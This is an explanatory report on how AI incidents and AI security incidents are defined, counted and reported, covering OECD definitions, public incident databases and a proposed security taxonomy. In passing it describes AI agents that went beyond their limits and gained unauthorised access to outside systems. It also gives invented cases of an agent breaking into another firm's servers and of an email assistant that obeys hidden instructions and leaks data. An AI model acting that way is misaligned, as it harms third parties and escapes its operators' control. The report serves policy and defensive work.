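# AI Incident Reporting: How AI Security Incidents Are Classified and What a Reporting Regime Could Capture

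## What counts as an AI incident, and what reports are for

AI incident reporting means telling someone outside an organisation that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Reports may go to a government agency, a professional body or a public database. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have long reported accidents this way, and governments have begun to ask the same of companies that build or run AI. The terms are not yet settled, so one engineer may call an event a security breach while another calls it a software fault. The duty to report the event can depend on which term applies.

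### Incidents, serious incidents and hazards

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024) drew them up in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* after reviewing more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which at least one AI system causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly, through its "development, use or malfunction". A serious AI incident involves the same kinds of harm, but more severe.

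| What suffers | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to a person or group | A death, or serious harm to a person or group |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Serious violation or serious breach |
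| Property, communities, the environment | Harm | Serious harm |

Perset and Aranda read these headings broadly. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes a company's financial losses and damage to its reputation. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, and "development" includes harm done before a system's release, for instance when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected material. They leave the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction, so two regulators could adopt the OECD wording in full and still classify the same event differently.

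An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" any of the harms in the middle column but has not yet done so. Hazards include near misses, which are events that came close to being incidents.

An invented example shows how the terms vulnerability, near miss and incident relate. A firm lets an AI assistant read and answer its email, and the assistant follows instructions that strangers hide in incoming messages. This weakness is a vulnerability, whether or not anyone exploits it. A near miss occurs when a hidden instruction tells the assistant to send the customer list to an outside address, but an employee notices and deletes the draft. An incident occurs a week later, when the same trick succeeds and criminals use the list to empty customers' bank accounts.

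One vulnerability produced two events here, and it could produce hundreds more at other firms that use the same assistant. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), a scheme for describing attacks on AI systems, notes that a single incident may also need several vulnerabilities. The email theft arguably needed two, since the assistant could also send messages without a person's approval.

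Some definitions of an AI incident don't require harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, as do some of the public databases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds this disagreement unresolved. It also lists a problem that matters for compiling statistics, which is whether the same model failing in the same way at many companies counts as one incident or many.

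The main argument for counting near misses is that they are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules, which reflect this reasoning, require investigators to look into near misses under a principle of no blame. If AI resembles medicine at all in this respect, a definition that requires harm excludes most of the evidence. It is hard to say whether it does, because no widely adopted system tracks AI near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. They also give the main counter-argument, which is that every extra category of reportable event adds work for the reporter, and more for the authority if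 its staff must read each report by hand.

### Target, tool and source

The word "security" causes a separate confusion because people use "AI security incident" and similar phrases for three different things, depending on the AI system's role.

An AI system may be the target of an incident, when someone steals it, corrupts it or puts it out of action. Bieringer and colleagues use "AI security incident" in this sense. The system may also be a tool, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails to victims. This is more clearly called a misuse incident. Or the system may be the source of the trouble, when an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator set. This is a control incident.

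Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, considered AI both as a tool for causing incidents and as a source of them. He worried about criminals or hostile states using AI to attack an electricity grid and, "more speculatively", about systems that escape their developers' control. The second concern was less speculative a year later, when *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cited real cases at the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

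For attacks on a target, security engineers have a settled test. They ask whether the event damaged any of three properties, which Bieringer and colleagues take from an international standard, ISO/IEC 27000:

- Confidentiality: information does not reach people or programs without authorisation. An attacker who coaxes a medical chatbot into reciting patients' records breaks it.
- Integrity: information stays accurate and complete. An attacker who secretly alters the data a model relies on, so that its answers come out wrong, breaks it.
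- Availability: authorised users can reach and use the system when they need it. An attacker who floods it with requests until it stops responding breaks it.

These properties belong to the system, while the OECD's four harms are to people and things in the world, so the two approaches differ on when an event starts to count. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) reproduces the US government's definition of a cyber incident from Presidential Policy Directive 41, which covers any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" one of the three properties of a computer system or the information on it. Under this definition, a break-in counts immediately, even if no one has been harmed yet. Bieringer and colleagues combine the two approaches by requiring an AI security incident to both affect one of the properties and lead to one of the OECD's harms.

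Control incidents fit the test awkwardly. If an agent breaks into a company's server, the company has clearly had a security incident, but nobody has attacked the AI system. Pustozerova and colleagues repeat a common division of the field, in which security protects the AI system from malicious outsiders and safety protects outsiders from the AI system. Under that division, the agent's break-in is a safety matter rather than a security one.

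An incident's label affects what its report should contain. After an attack, investigators need to know about the attacker and the weakness, which an engineer can often patch. When the system itself misbehaved, they need its instructions, its permissions and the sequence of steps it took, and there may be no single flaw to patch. Wei and Heim make the latter point and also warn that the categories overlap. For example, a user may use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and then use the model to help damage property, which makes it both target and tool.

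### What a report can do

There is no consensus on the purpose of AI incident reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues write that its precise goal "remains undefined", and Sidhu and colleagues attribute many of the differences between proposed reporting forms to this lack of consensus. Five uses come up repeatedly: warning others who run the same system, alerting someone with the power to contain the harm, helping investigators find the cause, adding to data that reveals trends, and giving regulators the evidence to enforce the law.

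Each use is reasonable, and a form or a deadline that suits one may spoil another.

The most obvious conflict is between reporting an incident quickly and explaining it. Containing an incident requires a report within hours, before anyone knows what went wrong. Dixon and Frase describe how guidelines under a 2014 law gave US federal agencies one hour to report cyber incidents to the national cybersecurity agency. To alert response teams sooner, the guidelines moved root cause analysis, which looks for the causes behind an incident's immediate trigger, to the end of the process. The usual compromise is a short first report that the reporter completes later.

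Tracking trends requires many reports in the same format, and the OECD has designed a form that leans towards this purpose. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 questions, chosen from 88 candidates. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Anyone can answer these, and a government could chart the results by type of harm. But a reporter can answer all seven without naming the AI system, its developer or the date, and such a report would be nearly useless as a warning to other users of the same system. The framework allows national authorities to make more of the questions mandatory, and an authority that wanted reports to serve as warnings would have to do so.

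Warning others is also in tension with secrecy. Wei and Heim observe that learning from safety hazards depends on sharing information about them, but the details of a security vulnerability may help the next attacker. A public notice that explains exactly how the email assistant in the example above leaked its customer list also gives attackers instructions for causing a similar leak.

The deepest conflict is between using reports to learn and using them to enforce rules. People tell investigators more when they can't be fired or fined for what they say, but a regulator who wants to hold a company responsible needs to be able to use what the company discloses. Wei and Heim reviewed nine US industries with established reporting, from dams to pharmaceuticals, and concluded that systems rarely pursue both goals at once.

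Wei and Heim's model of a learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions, may not use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US railway regulator copied it, with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that a similar system for AI would do better without effort, since developers compete fiercely and already keep technical details from one another.

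Some evidence also supports using reports for enforcement. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023) of US state laws that make companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms take more care when they expect to have to report breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data but left room for interpretation, and companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, breach complaints fell by 13.1%.

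### Who reports: the hybrid proposal of 2024

Who should report also depends on the aim. In March 2024 Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguished three types of reporting. Mandatory reporting legally requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting permits and encourages people to report incidents, often under clear guidelines. Citizen reporting is a looser form of voluntary reporting, open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

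Dixon and Frase argue that no reporting channel works by itself, and draw much of their evidence from medicine. New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the same state over a similar period. The gap probably overstates the effect of making reporting mandatory, because the voluntary system asked only for events that ended in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with leading to new protocols against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, after which such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A one-year drop in such small numbers is only weak evidence that the protocols worked.

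Mandatory reporting yields only what the rule-makers thought to ask for, and a new technology tends to fail in ways they did not foresee. Citizen reports can catch those failures, but only when the harm is visible to outsiders and someone writes it up.

Dixon and Frase therefore proposed a hybrid of all three channels. One federal authority would set minimum requirements, and agencies and private bodies would adapt them to their own fields. They also proposed a standard classification of AI harms, an independent board to investigate the worst cases, and something like a flight recorder for AI systems. In January 2025, CSET then listed what a mandatory report should contain, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and who was affected.

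The proposal reflects conditions in early 2024. Dixon and Frase found then that AI reporting rules were in force only in China, with drafts under discussion in the European Union, Brazil and Canada. They also found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents of every kind, both of which relied on the public. By July 2025 Wei and Heim counted two jurisdictions with mandates for general-purpose AI, China and the EU, and California and New York have since passed laws. The three channels are still a useful way to classify existing reporting systems.

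### Five test events

Definitions are easier to judge against cases, so this report uses the five invented events below, labelled A to E. They differ in whether there was an attacker, whether harm followed and what part the AI system played. Readers can check whether each event counts under a given definition or law, who would have to report it and how soon.

- Event A: Poisoned training data, meaning examples that an attacker has tampered with, makes a hospital's AI model misread scans. A patient comes to harm.
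- Event B: A thief copies the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run it. Nobody knows of any harm yet.
- Event C: A criminal uses a model that runs on its developer's own servers to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. The messages go to staff of an electricity grid. Investigators catch the criminal before any outage.
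- Event D: During an internal test at an AI company, an agent enters another firm's servers. Nobody instructed it to, and nobody suffers an injury.
- Event E: An employer uses an AI model to screen job applications, and the model rejects women because they are women. No attacker has any part in it.

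## The public incident databases and why their counts cannot be compared

Mandatory reports on AI incidents mostly stay with the authorities that receive them, so published statistics come largely from databases of news stories. Two of these databases are meant to cover all kinds of AI harm. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, whose human editors choose the entries. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (formerly the AI Incidents Monitor), which uses language models to select entries.

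### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began the work that became the database in late 2018, and it opened in November 2020. He modeled it on aviation, where airlines learn from an archive of one another's accidents. In the database, a "report" is a single published source, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, and an "incident" is the event behind it. Anyone can submit a report. An editor then searches the existing records and attaches the report to an incident if the event is already there. Otherwise the editor considers opening a new incident.

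The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions for that decision. Did a specific event happen? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if not the exact model? Did the system help cause the event? Was anyone or anything harmed, or credibly close to being harmed? Does at least one source support the essentials? The third question usually comes down to whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The bar for harm is fairly low. A court filing with invented citations can qualify even if the lawyers later correct it, but an outage that merely annoys thousands of chatbot users does not.

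Near harm counts as an incident only when something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies, but it usually doesn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Weaknesses and risks without a qualifying event go into a separate class called "issues", which McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed after such submissions had built up in the review queue.

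The editors write a title and a short description, then label who developed the system, who deployed it, who suffered harm and which systems were involved. They record what the sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true. Researchers can add further labels, but they have been slow to label the whole collection. In 2024 the database held a little over 750 incidents and 3,000 reports when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) was written. The paper reports that 214 incidents had been labelled with CSET's taxonomy of harms and 188 with a second taxonomy, which covers the technical causes of failures.

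### The OECD monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process that runs every day:

1. A news service called Event Registry reads more than 150,000 articles a day and bundles those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes the events that carry AI tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
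3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common answer wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and the labels, including type of harm, severity and country, from three articles by different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

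The OECD does not verify the articles. The third step also means that the majority of articles can determine whether harm is classified as having already happened, even when the majority is wrong.

Trends in the monitor's counts are hard to read for two reasons. An older machine-learning method sorted entries before November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling those entries. The OECD also gives two figures for how many entries the monitor produces a day, about 10 and about 30, which would make about 3,650 or 10,950 a year.

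### Why the sizes differ

Several smaller collections focus on security. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is inspired by the CVE programme, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Huntr is a platform where registered users submit security flaws. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has an AI Risk Database and a set of case studies attached to ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues collected another set of incidents from anonymous reports. Bieringer and colleagues tabulated the sizes of these collections in July 2026.

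| Collection | Entries | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Over 16,600 | News media |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Submissions by registered users |
| MITRE's AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Submissions by registered users |
| AVID | Over 1,500 | Research papers and media |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Media and research papers |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Research papers and media |

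The OECD monitor is about eleven times the size of the AI Incident Database, although both start from news about similar kinds of harm. Much of the gap arises because the monitor scans the world's news automatically and includes hazards, while the AI Incident Database needs someone to submit a source and an editor to process it.

Huntr and the AI Risk Database list reproducible flaws, whether or not an attacker has used them. AVID is about as large as the AI Incident Database, but the similarity is meaningless because one lists vulnerabilities and the other lists harmful events. The two smallest collections are probably small because victims seldom publish the details of an attack. The ratio of 31 case studies to 16,600 news entries does not show that attacks make up a fifth of one percent of AI incidents.

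### What counts as one

Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AI Incident Database, searched it for incidents that were hard to fit to their own rules. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The database records the whole scandal as one incident, but the editors could instead have counted the harm to each family separately. The dates are also unclear, because nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the process or when the harm to the families could be said to have ended.

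Security incidents raise the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose criminals exploit one flaw in an AI email assistant to rob 40 firms. A vulnerability database would have one entry for the flaw, while a count of victims would give 40. In the AI Incident Database, the total depends on press coverage. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a campaign as one incident and also give separate incident numbers to attacks within it that have their own well-documented date, victim or consequences. If press coverage documents five of the 40 attacks that well, the database may list six incidents, one for the campaign and five for the individual attacks.

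Suppose a year later criminals find ten new flaws and use each against a single firm. Exploited flaws have risen from one to ten, while victims have fallen from 40 to ten. The second year would look worse to someone who fixes software but better to an insurer.

Real entries vary even more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite stories that combined many cases. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two of the composite stories.

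Duplicates inflate totals further. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A suicide in March and the family's lawsuit in June could therefore appear as two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

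### What the press notices

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI played a part. A record must exist, and it must reach a person willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database.

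Some incidents are also more likely to be missed than others. A chatbot's shocking answer in English that goes viral and draws an apology from the company will almost certainly be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be. The database's founder noted in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or sensational. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found the same dependence on news and trade media in AIAAIC, another long-running public database.

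Companies know far more than journalists about how their own systems fail, and McGregor had hoped that they would share this knowledge. Eight years later, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this has not happened as he hoped. In his view, a plaintiff's lawyer could use a candid written account of a harm and its cause against the company, so the firms that best understand a failure have the most reason not to write it down. He thinks governments have also held back from collecting data on harms because doing so can increase the liabilities of powerful companies.

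### Was there harm, and how bad was it?

Even when an event is well reported, it may be unclear whether it caused harm. In one AI Incident Database entry, YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether any of those viewers were harmed, although they see a danger to society. They also point out that saying an AI system caused a harm requires a claim about what would have happened without it, which no investigator can observe. Mandatory reporting would reduce this uncertainty but not end it, because companies may have lost the logs or never kept them.

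CSET designed its 2023 AI Harm Framework to make such judgements more uniform. Annotators trace a "chain of harm", the series of events that leads from the use of an AI system to the outcome. They record AI harm only if a direct link connects the system's behaviour to what the victim suffered. The accompanying taxonomy separates tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually depends on social norms or cultural context. It also separates events that did harm from near misses and from issues.

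The CSET team repeatedly revised its definitions and examples to help annotators agree. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced disagreements but did not remove them, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports a small pilot that measured the disagreement. The tracker uses a language model to label entries from the AI Incident Database, and its severity scale, which builds on CSET's taxonomy, runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In the pilot, two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for severity on each of ten types of harm. The team measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. Kappa was 0.31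 for severity, which is "fair" on the usual scale, and 0.56 when the reviewers sorted the same incidents into the risk levels of the EU AI Act.

The team then compared eight language models' labels with those the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or beat the human score on severity, though that score was low. Four models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the team rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human agreement on all five sets of labels. But the team had tuned those instructions on the same ten incidents, and MIT plans to check the result on others.

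Because experts disagree this much, a chart showing that incidents became more severe from one year to the next would be convincing only if the difference were large and the raters were consistent. Comparing severity between two databases is even harder because each has its own scale and raters.

### What the labels show

Some researchers avoid totals and look at what share of incidents has a given cause. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, did this for CSET. She studied more than 200 incidents that CSET had already labelled and derived six ways in which AI leads to harm. The first three are intentional:

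- Harm by design: the developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
- Misuse: a user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose, as when state-sponsored hackers used ChatGPT for phishing.
- Attacks on AI systems: an attacker makes a system leak information, misbehave or stop working, or gets around its safeguards.
- AI failure: the system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results. The database has at least eleven incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest.
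- Failure of human oversight: the people who should catch the errors don't. A voice-recognition system flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious, and staff still declared more than half of those tests invalid. The UK government cancelled visas on the strength of the results.
- Integration harm: the system works as intended but does damage in its setting. Starbucks scheduled shifts with an algorithm that followed predicted customer numbers, and its workers ended up with unpredictable hours and pay.

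CSET had not chosen the original incidents at random, so Hoffmann tested the categories on a random sample of 200. She linked 89 of them to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism, and found that most incidents were unintentional. In 48 incidents, she could not tell misuse from harm by design because outsiders could not see which model the culprits had used or what its developer had intended. Most of the attacks on AI systems in the database are experiments by security researchers that harmed no one outside the experiment. The attacks that did lead to harm were mostly jailbreaks, and the database contains little on sabotage or theft.

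MIT's tracker labels many more entries, 1,600 according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. MIT's timeline shows that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents. The share of incidents caused on purpose has also risen every year since 2021.

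These shares do not depend on the total number of entries, but they do depend on what the press covers. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents whatever fits current public debates, and she suspects that integration harm gets too little attention compared with misuse of generative AI. Criminals probably committed more fraud with AI over those years, given how much better the tools became, but nobody can tell from the labels how much of the rise came from crime and how much from journalists' interest in it.

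### The missing denominator

Researchers can show that flying has become safer because they know how much people fly. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. For most AI systems, nobody outside the developer knows how much people use them, so outsiders cannot turn a count of incidents into a rate.

Suppose a database records 100 harmful events from a million uses of an AI system in one year, and 200 from three million uses in the next. The count has doubled, but the rate per use has fallen by a third, from one in 10,000 to one in 15,000. That comparison assumes the database caught the same fraction of harmful events in both years. If it caught 10% in the first year and 5% in the second, the true number rose from 1,000 to 4,000, and the rate per use rose by a third. The same two counts could therefore come from a system that is becoming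 safer or one that is becoming more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing figures for chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Combining this with estimates of total chatbot use, they calculated that such conversations in the United States rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, bad responses grew by a factor of 1.7 while conversations tripled, so the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%.

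The evidence for that improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's own evaluations. The number of bad responses is the number of conversations multiplied by failure rates derived from those evaluations, and the same rates were applied to every other chatbot. After allowing for rough margins of error, the conclusion that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell received a weight of only 58.6%.

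The method fails more often on security incidents. Mengesha and colleagues also tried it on AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify either trend. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unreported, so both the harm and the exposure are uncertain.

The OECD has used a different denominator, the volume of news. In a lecture on the monitor's data, its team found that incidents were rising but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable. This suggests that much of the rise in the monitor's count comes from growing coverage of AI generally. The share does not measure whether any given use of AI has become more or less likely to cause harm.

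### The five test events

If all five test events became public, the two general databases would probably treat them as follows.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A: poisoned model harms a patient | Incident | Incident |
| B: stolen model weights, no known harm | Issue, or out of scope | Hazard, or nothing |
| C: phishing of grid staff, stopped in time | Incident, as near harm | Hazard |
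| D: agent enters another firm's servers | Incident | Incident or hazard |
| E: hiring model rejects women | Incident | Incident |

Event B fits worst because the AI system did nothing to cause the theft. Losing the weights damages the developer's property, but Atherton and McGregor exclude break-ins in which AI is only the target. Event C qualifies for the AI Incident Database because real people received the messages and outside investigators stopped the attack. An editor would probably have left it out if a spam filter had deleted the messages on arrival. Event D began as an internal test, which would normally exclude it, but the agent gained actual unauthorised access to someone else's system. Its label in the OECD monitor would depend on whether most of the articles described the intrusion as harm or as a warning.

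AVID or MITRE's collections might also include the weakness behind event A if someone worked out that an attacker had poisoned the data. A hospital that saw only a misread scan would have no reason to suspect poisoning, and the event could enter the public databases as an ordinary AI failure.

All of this depends on the events becoming public, and very few people would know enough to publicize three of them. The developer would have to disclose the theft in event B. In event D, either the AI company or the firm whose servers the agent entered would have to disclose what happened. Each woman in event E would see only her own rejection, so the pattern might not become known until someone compared the women's applications with the men's in a lawsuit or audit.

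## A taxonomy built for AI security incidents

News stories seldom explain how an attack on an AI system worked or which defences it got past, so databases that rely on the news contain few of these details. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer and colleagues propose a taxonomy, a fixed set of fields and categories, for collecting them from the people who have them. The team comes from both organisations that would file incident reports and organisations that would receive them, including IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks, Germany's federal information security office and the non-profit behind the AI Incident Database.

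### What the definition lets in

The taxonomy defines an AI security incident as an event, circumstance or series of events that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to at least one of the OECD's four kinds of harm. These harms include breaches of intellectual property rights.

A series of events can be one incident, so an attacker who slips hundreds of bad examples into a dataset over six months causes one incident. An AI system also includes the components around its model, so an attack on the filter that screens a chatbot's inputs would count as an AI security incident, but the theft of an AI company's payroll records would not.

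The three security properties exclude most misuse. In event C, the phishing of grid staff, the model wrote what its user asked for, and nobody damaged its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the criminal had to jailbreak the model first, its integrity arguably suffered, but investigators stopped the scheme before it did any harm. Event D is probably excluded too, because the agent breached the confidentiality of another firm's ordinary servers, which are not an AI system.

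The definition does not mention an attacker, so it covers event E, the hiring model that rejects women. Integrity means accuracy and completeness, and the taxonomy's guidance for annotators lists bias as one way a system can lose it. The model is biased and violates the applicants' rights, so event E meets both conditions. The team is very unlikely to have intended this. *Mind the Gap*, a companion position paper by Bieringer and colleagues, restricts AI security incidents to those that attacks cause. The reporting form addresses the question only through a field on the attacker's intent, where one sample answer is "no", for a user who didn't know that a model had no training on a particular disease.

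On a literal reading of the harm requirement, event B, the theft of model weights, is an incident as soon as the thief has the copy, even though nobody has yet used the weights to hurt anyone. Copying them breaches the developer's intellectual property rights, provided that local law protects weights (as trade secrets, for instance). Perset and Aranda also count a company's financial losses as harm to property.

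But the theft qualifies for a minor reason. It matters mostly because of what the thief, or a buyer, could do with the model later, and the definition doesn't cover future harm. Suppose the developer learns that an intruder had access to the weights for a week but can't tell whether the intruder copied them. The danger is nearly as great, but the definition excludes the event because nobody can identify a harm. *Mind the Gap* borrows a cybersecurity definition that also covers events which "potentially" jeopardise one of the three properties, so it would include the week of access.

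### Two records for one event

Bieringer and colleagues split each report into two linked records. The vulnerability record describes the AI system and its weakness, and the incident record describes what happened. Each record has a field for listing records of the other kind, because vulnerabilities and incidents do not match one to one.

If ten hospitals use models trained on the same poisoned dataset, the first hospital to find the cause can describe the vulnerability, and the other nine can link to that description. A researcher can then report both ten incidents and one vulnerability, rather than having to choose one count.

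The vulnerability record has 17 fields and the incident record has 18. A shortened report on event A might look like this, with invented details and omitting names, dates and identification numbers.

| Record | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Model type and version | Image classifier, version 2.1 |
| Vulnerability | Intended use | Flag possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to check |
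| Vulnerability | Supply chain: data | Public collection of 60,000 scans, plus 3,000 from the hospital |
| Vulnerability | Supply chain: weights | Adapted from a free image model |
| Vulnerability | Attack | Data poisoning: someone uploaded scans that show tumours and labelled them healthy |
| Incident | Lifecycle stage | Operation and monitoring |
| Incident | Access | Anyone could add scans to the public collection; only the supplier could change the model |
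| Incident | Security measures | The supplier checked for corrupt files but not for false labels |
| Incident | Fail-safe measures | A radiologist looked again only at scans the model had flagged |
| Incident | Attacker's intent | Probably deliberate: 400 false labels came from one account |
| Incident | Resulting harm | Physical health: a patient's treatment began five months late |
| Incident | Security impact | Integrity: the model passed diseased scans as healthy |
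| Incident | Generalization | Other models may have the same fault if their developers used this collection |

The last entry is probably the most useful, because other suppliers can use it to judge whether they need to worry. They can also learn from the entries on defences that a check for corrupt files would not have helped.

The hospital could not write most of this report by itself. It knows about the patient and the radiologist, but only the supplier knows where the training data came from. Even the supplier might get the cause wrong. *Mind the Gap* concedes that it may be impossible to prove what made a model misbehave, and that finding a malicious example in the data does not prove that the example changed the model.

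### Do different people fill it in the same way?

Bieringer and colleagues held twelve calls with experts while developing the taxonomy, and tried it on 16 incidents in a first round of coding. Three coders then tagged the same five incidents.

The team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two coders share divided by the number of distinct tags they used in total. It ranges from 0 for no shared tags to 1 for identical sets. If two coders each apply six tags and five match, they have used seven distinct tags, so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. The coders' results ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71, while ChatGPT reached only about 0.55.

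This is a decent result for a new scheme, but the evidence is thin. With only five incidents, a single easy one can noticeably change the mean. The coders had also helped write the paper, so they knew what each field was supposed to mean, while a hospital's IT department would have only the written instructions.

The index also does not correct for matches that occur by chance, which can be frequent. Two people who each choose six tags at random from a list of 12 will score about 0.35 on average. If the list has only eight tags, they will score about 0.6. Whether 0.71 is impressive or mediocre therefore depends on how many tags were plausible for each incident. The score is also not comparable with the 0.31 that MIT's reviewers reached on severity, because MIT used a measure that does correct for chance.

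ChatGPT's lower score is weak evidence against automated tagging, given how well Claude Opus 4.6 did in MIT's equally small pilot.

### Objections to the form

One complaint is that the form is too bureaucratic. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts. The shortest form, which OpenAI uses on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd, had seven fields, and the longest, MITRE's, had 53. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. The taxonomy has 35 fields across two records, which favours the recipients.

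Bieringer and colleagues accept that reporting has to be easy, because the number of AI incidents could become very large. Whereas a software bug is a single defect, an attacker can trick a model in a new way with every query. Companies now handle a serious software exposure by bringing together engineers, security staff, lawyers and press officers, and they could not do that thousands of times. Bieringer and colleagues propose reusing existing documents, especially model cards, in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits. This would save work on the vulnerability record but very little on the incident record.

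In *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's website, members of the same team say the extra security fields are "not bureaucratic overhead", because defenders need them to prevent the next attack. They compare two failures of a facial recognition camera. In one, the camera fails to recognise people with certain features as human. In the other, burglars alter their faces so that a home security camera misses them. To deal with the burglars, defenders need to know how hard the trick is, how many criminals know it and which other cameras share the same parts, but these details matter little in the first case.

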